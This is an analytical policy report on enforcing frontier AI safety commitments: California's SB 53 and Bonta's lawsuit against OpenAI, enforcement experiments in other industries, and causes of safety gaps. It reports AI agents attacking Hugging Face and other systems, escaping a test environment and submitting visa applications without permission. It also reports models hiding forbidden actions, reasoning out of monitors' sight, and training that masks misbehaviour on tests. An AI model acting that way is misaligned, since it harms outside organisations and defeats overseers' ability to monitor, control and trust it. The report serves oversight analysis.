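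Bonta also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he approved the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. It includes security commitments, among them an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. This gave the state a way to hold OpenAI to safety promises without relying on SB 53. But CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that experts and advocates feared the for-profit company could end up in charge despite the nonprofit's nominal control. It also reports that important questions about the safeguards against this remained unanswered.

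In Bonta's November lawsuit, the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its testing, so a similar claim would be harder to bring against a developer that had made no promises. The nuisance claim depends on the danger, which the state says extends to anyone who uses systems connected to the internet. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI's agents also carried out other attacks, including on foreign government databases that hold health information.

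The case also shows how hard it can be to get information from a company, even with legal powers. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI responds that it has published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A court has not yet decided who is right.

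Other states acted without a frontier AI law of their own. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

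That definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but it would miss events that are nearly as worrying. The July outage happened inside OpenAI's own systems, so no other organisation's security was at stake. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model had acted on the outside world without permission, but apparently without getting past anyone's security.

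Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that monitoring and extra staff would cost smaller developers proportionally more and could create a "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier about the cost of regulation for young companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern has some merit, but SB 53 already exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. If the new duties had the same exemption, they would mainly affect companies that could afford them. Kimura also accepts that the rules might be needed even if they helped OpenAI.

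Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's earlier behaviour over SB 53, welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. But OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition was still unchanged when Newsom took up the question in September.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

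On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked state agencies how to strengthen California's AI laws. The agencies had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those that companies had recently reported. They also had to consider placing independent auditors inside large developers, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. They had until 16 November to respond.

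The order also sped up two laws Newsom had signed earlier in September. One creates a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to follow baseline standards set by the state, allow independent testing during training and after release, and show that they could shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors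 to companies, which would reduce the pressure that Saurous described.

Wider reporting would address the narrow duty, while independent testing would help officials discover breaches.

None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that legislators had drafted but not passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that a special session could let the bills take effect immediately, but that the decision to call one would more likely fall to the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Without a special session or a two-thirds vote for urgent legislation, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after New York and Illinois start using the current definition.

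## What happened in other industries when pledges were backed by enforcement?

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether enforcement makes developers keep their promises. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has yet led to a publicly reported fine for a frontier developer. Enforcement has a longer record in factories and other workplaces. In three of the studies below, sites were randomly selected for closer checks, so these studies are better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of AI developers so far.

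### The chemical industry's pledge without penalties

During the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable view of the US chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The most damaging event for its reputation was an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

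Responsible Care, like today's safety frameworks, let companies set their own targets. Its pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

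In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether an industry could regulate itself without penalties for companies that fell short. They saw reasons it might work. Executives met regularly, so laggards risked embarrassment in front of their peers, and companies could learn from each other. But a careless company could also join to hide behind the reputation of careful ones.

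The researchers used the emissions data that companies had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They classed a company as relatively dirty if its plants emitted more than that.

Relatively dirty companies were more likely to join the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the improvement, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

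Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the study missed. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, for example, which would have made them look dirtier. In a version of the analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

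King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies police each other. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them, so the regulator's backing may not explain all of the difference.

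The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

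### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if officials closely watched them and their competitors. The finding about competitors fits the theory that precautions are easier for a company to take when its rivals face the same pressure.

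However, facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense of obligation, depending on how officials go about it. Another explanation is that a company that promises to reform only under threat of a penalty is probably more reluctant to begin with. The threats were not assigned at random, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes.

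Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to keep their promises. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by the same two researchers, found a similar split among facilities that had committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. But the evidence of improvement was strong only among facilities with clean records. Voluntary promises can therefore accompany real progress, contrary to what Responsible Care might suggest, but they seem to achieve least at the companies that most need to change.

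### Random safety inspections in California

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent accidents, because regulators tend to visit the places that look most dangerous, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if inspections help. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

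California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which largely avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency picked with 409 similar ones it could have picked but did not.

The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the companies' survival. They could have missed a small effect with only 818 workplaces, but the results are evidence against the claim that inspections seriously damage businesses.

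The comparison measures the total effect of an inspection, so it can't separate whether employers acted because they feared a fine or because an inspector pointed out a hazard nobody had noticed. Employers also pay part of the cost of injuries through workers' compensation, which gives them a reason besides fines to fix a hazard once they know about it. A company whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders has less reason to act on an inspector's advice.

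### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence if caught filing false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

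Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for a two-year reform, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
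- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. Across all pollutants, auditors there reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. They favoured figures just under the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than much lower ones. The table shows how often readings of airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

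| | Auditors' reports | Independent repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **Reformed system** | 39% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the table shows that some remained. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

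About six months after the last audit, plants under the reform also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The reform raised the chance of detection without raising the fine.

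The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because many of the plants that cut their pollution were still far above those limits. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

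The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure each one separately. But auditors started reporting noticeably more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The reform also relied on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. More honest audits might have changed little if the plants had not faced penalties like these.

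### When more inspections did little

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, a much less encouraging result than in the first experiment.

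In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants selected for extra inspections and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, the plants it was most willing to punish.

Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. When it could choose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. It still had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

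These results are hard to reconcile with California's, where random inspections clearly helped. This may be because California's employers could save money by preventing injuries, while Gujarat's factories mostly saved money by polluting. The studies also measured different harms under very different regulators, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

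All of these studies had a measurable outcome, such as injuries or the concentration of a pollutant. In Gujarat, an engineer could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney about ten days later. An outsider could likewise repeat a developer's test on the same AI model and expose an invented result. But repeating a test cannot show whether it measures the right danger. Rerunning the tests would not have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example. The Gujarat reform is therefore a better guide to checking whether developers report their tests honestly than to deciding whether a model is safe.

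The number of companies matters too. The false reports in Gujarat stood out partly because so many readings clustered just below the limit. With only about a dozen frontier developers, a similar pattern would be hard to see, and little could be learned from an experiment that randomly assigned some of them to stricter rules. But an AI regulator could assign specialists to every major developer, while Gujarat's regulator had about 20,000 plants to watch.

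The biggest problem with comparing factories to AI developers is that factories cause the same kinds of harm repeatedly, so a regulator can learn from one violation and punish a company in time to prevent the next. After an AI catastrophe, it might be too late for that, so enforcement would have to focus on precautions and near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it has few operators and rare disasters. But the evidence that self-regulation worked there comes from a case study, and nuclear companies did not compete as AI developers do.

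### Lessons for AI regulators

Responsible Care gives regulators reason not to treat a signature as evidence of care. This is relevant in the EU, where companies that signed the code of practice can expect fewer requests for information. The Clean Air Act studies suggest that a company's past record would be a better reason to relax scrutiny. A developer that had repeatedly kept checkable promises would earn some trust.

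The Gujarat auditor experiment suggests that independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, as well as on formal rules. Under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor could still hope that a lenient report would bring more work. California's proposal that officials might assign auditors is closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. The experiment also supports paying auditors enough to do the job and having someone else repeat part of their work.

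Gujarat's second experiment showed that more inspections may achieve little if officials do not know where to look. If the EU's AI Office sent every developer twice as many questions, it could produce more paperwork without uncovering the most dangerous conduct. It would probably gain more from learning which unreleased models are the most capable and which have already got around their developers' controls. Wider incident reporting would help by giving officials a better idea of which companies and models to examine first.

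## What else could explain the gaps?

Factory owners generally know how to filter smoke or put a guard on a machine, so an inspector mainly has to give them a reason to do it. AI developers sometimes lack a method as well as a reason, because the science is immature. Competition, the people in charge and the companies' own lobbying could also produce safety gaps, and each of these causes would leave somewhat different evidence than weak enforcement would.

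### Immature science

Nobody yet knows how to do some of what safety frameworks call for. If this is the main cause of the gaps, the most careful companies should fall short in the same places as the careless ones, and heavy fines should do little to close them.

Good recent evidence supports this view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalizes poorly. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real targets or tried to hide forbidden actions.

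Monitoring models may also be getting harder. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer could therefore keep a promise to read its models' reasoning and still catch fewer problems than before.

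Experiments that Anthropic described in May 2026 suggest that a badly designed law could make safety gaps worse. When researchers trained models on cases resembling a test for misbehaviour, the models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it hides misbehaviour without reducing it much. A law that fined developers for failing a fixed test would tempt them to train models this way.

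In the same experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs worked better. It improved the model's behavior in situations very different from the training material.

Automated research may also solve some of these problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. Each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures, held up in separate audits and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The state of the science is therefore a weak explanation when a large developer leaves such a failure untreated. But Chen and colleagues chose failures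 that public benchmarks already measure, which leaves out the harder problem of supervising work that people cannot judge reliably.

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. The blog post *Alignment is not solved* argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as a human could too, and that such a researcher is in sight. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

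The July 2026 AI Safety Index partly supports the view that immature science explains the gaps. All nine companies got their lowest grade, or tied for their lowest, in "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. One reviewer objected that the industry's favourite research methods can detect problems without preventing them.

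However, grades in this domain also depend on things that any large developer could do today, such as publishing a strategy or supporting outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and immature science can hardly explain that. The top grades of D+ are therefore better evidence of immature science than the F grades.

When a safety method doesn't exist yet, a law can still make developers wait until somebody invents it. Immature science explains why a safeguard is missing, but not why a company trains or releases a model without it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

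### Competition between companies and countries

Companies that go ahead despite safety gaps usually cite competition from rivals. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. If competition contributes to safety gaps independently of weak enforcement, the gaps should widen as rivals catch up, even if the law stays the same. A company with a long lead should also take more care without being forced to.

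Within one country, competition is hard to separate from weak enforcement, because in the two-developer game a large enough penalty would remove the temptation that rivalry creates. Competition between countries is more clearly a separate cause, since no authority can bind everyone. California and the EU can regulate a Chinese company that sells there, but they cannot stop it from training a model in China. Amodei argues that if careful developers stayed out of AI, the technology might end up with authoritarian governments.

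By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute points out that these conditions were demanding, since well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that thinks the conditions are unlikely to be met can make such an offer without expecting to have to act on it.

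The next agreement was less demanding. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves".

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

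In November OpenAI suggested something closer to a rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

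Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted every frontier developer to agree to limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore outlines a duty and a possible way to detect breaches, but it names no authority to enforce the duty and no consequence for breaching it.

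Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw three problems with the measure, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes:

- Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.
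- A developer could change its training so that the score looked worse while the model remained just as capable. This would cost it almost nothing.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score depends on the data a developer uses and on how it splits text into pieces. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds, following Anthropic, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities once all its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds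 up AI research.

This exchange suggests that distrust is only part of what prevents a deal. Even companies that fully trusted each other would need a measure that worked, so immature science also makes it harder to restrain competition.

The companies have at least accepted some competitive disadvantages. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Competition therefore does not rule out all restraint, but a company can accept a delay much more easily than a limit with no end date.

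### Leadership and culture

Competition and weak enforcement affect all the leading American developers, but these companies behave differently. The obvious explanation is that their leaders believe different things, hire different people and give safety staff different amounts of power. If so, we would expect a company's conduct to change when its leadership changes, even if the law stays the same, and we would expect some companies to keep expensive promises that nobody enforces.

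Differences in leaders' attitudes could also explain some of the gaps. Meta's attitude to advanced AI shifted after a change of leadership, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use while the Pentagon was pressing it to drop them. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks, and Mistral came last in the institute's AI Safety Index.

Leaders' views matter most in companies where nobody else can stop a release. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers. Safety at such a company depends on a few people, so it can improve or worsen quickly.

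Concern about AI risk does not guarantee careful practice, though. Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047, the strictest of California's bills, yet his company, xAI, got a failing grade in the index. The institute also found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

Outside pressure can also move companies with different cultures in the same direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed these policies and sought defence partnerships. Culture does not explain this broad shared change, though it may explain why Anthropic kept two specific limits.

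The evidence on culture is thin because outsiders mostly see documents. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture for this reason. Some gaps that look cultural may also come from differences in money, size or products.

### Lobbying

Developers also help decide how much enforcement there is. If they lobbied to keep it weak, weak enforcement is partly a result of the same reluctance that causes the gaps. The table shows the positions the Future of Life Institute had recorded by November 2025.

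| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Opposed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | No public stance | None recorded | Supported |
| **Google DeepMind** | Opposed | Opposed by a trade group representing Google | Opposed by a group with ties to Google | Warned that state rules could hinder innovation |
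| **Meta** | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through affiliated groups | Supported |
| **xAI** | Supported by Musk | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

Companies lobbied in Europe too. In 2023 OpenAI pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, and Google DeepMind wanted the rules to target applications instead of general-purpose models.

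If lobbying matters, we would expect legislators to drop the provisions that companies most dislike, and they often have. SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability under industry pressure, and New York dropped compulsory audits. We would also expect the companies that fight regulation hardest to have the largest gaps, but the evidence for that is poor. Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 and came third of nine in the July index, while xAI came seventh.

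Lobbying also makes it harder to measure what enforcement achieves. Suppose reluctant developers skip safeguards and persuade a state to pass only a weak law. The state would then have both weak enforcement and large gaps, even if a stricter law would have changed nothing.

Some developers have since asked for more regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, and in September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Anthropic's position has shifted more than once. It opposed preemption in 2025, but when it endorsed SB 53 that September, it said the federal government was better placed than the states to deal with frontier safety. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws because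 these "felt like all that was possible".

There is some support for that explanation. When Amodei again asked for federal rules covering all frontier developers, the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Developers have so far been more successful at stopping rules than at obtaining them. This suggests that politicians had their own reasons for keeping enforcement weak, and that lobbying worked partly because they already agreed with it. But companies that spent years opposing rules are also partly responsible for the resulting lack of them.

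### Which explanation fits which gap?

These explanations compete less once the gaps are sorted into kinds.

| Kind of gap | Examples | Best explanation | What else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undisclosed practice** | A safety report published weeks after a release; an unpublished whistleblower policy | Weak enforcement | Leadership; a genuine need for secrecy about security |
| **Skipped known measure** | No human uplift trial; outside tests finished only after broad internal use | Competition that no enforcement restrains | Leadership; lobbying against compulsory checks |
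| **Unsolved technical problem** | Alignment training that fails in new situations; reasoning that a model does not write down | Immature science | Competition, which discourages waiting |

A company that withholds a document usually has the information already and could publish it with little effort, so scientific difficulty and competitive pressure do little to explain the withholding. Disclosure also changed more visibly than other conduct as legal deadlines approached. Leadership still makes a difference, because some companies publish things that no law requires.

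Rivals' behaviour matters most when a developer is deciding whether to skip a known safety measure, because skipping it saves time or money. A developer that runs a human uplift trial may launch later than one that doesn't, unless the law requires everyone to run one. Companies that lobby against compulsory testing therefore help preserve the competitive pressure that they also complain about.

When no one knows how to solve a safety problem, fining developers for failing to solve it would mostly punish them for not knowing how. A rule against proceeding could still work, as long as someone could tell when it was safe to continue.

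A single incident can involve all three kinds of gap, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did. Cutting a test environment off from the internet is ordinary security work, and OpenAI did it badly. The company also did not disclose its earlier trouble with the agents until August. But even with a better sandbox and faster disclosure, OpenAI would not have known how to train agents that reliably don't try to get out.
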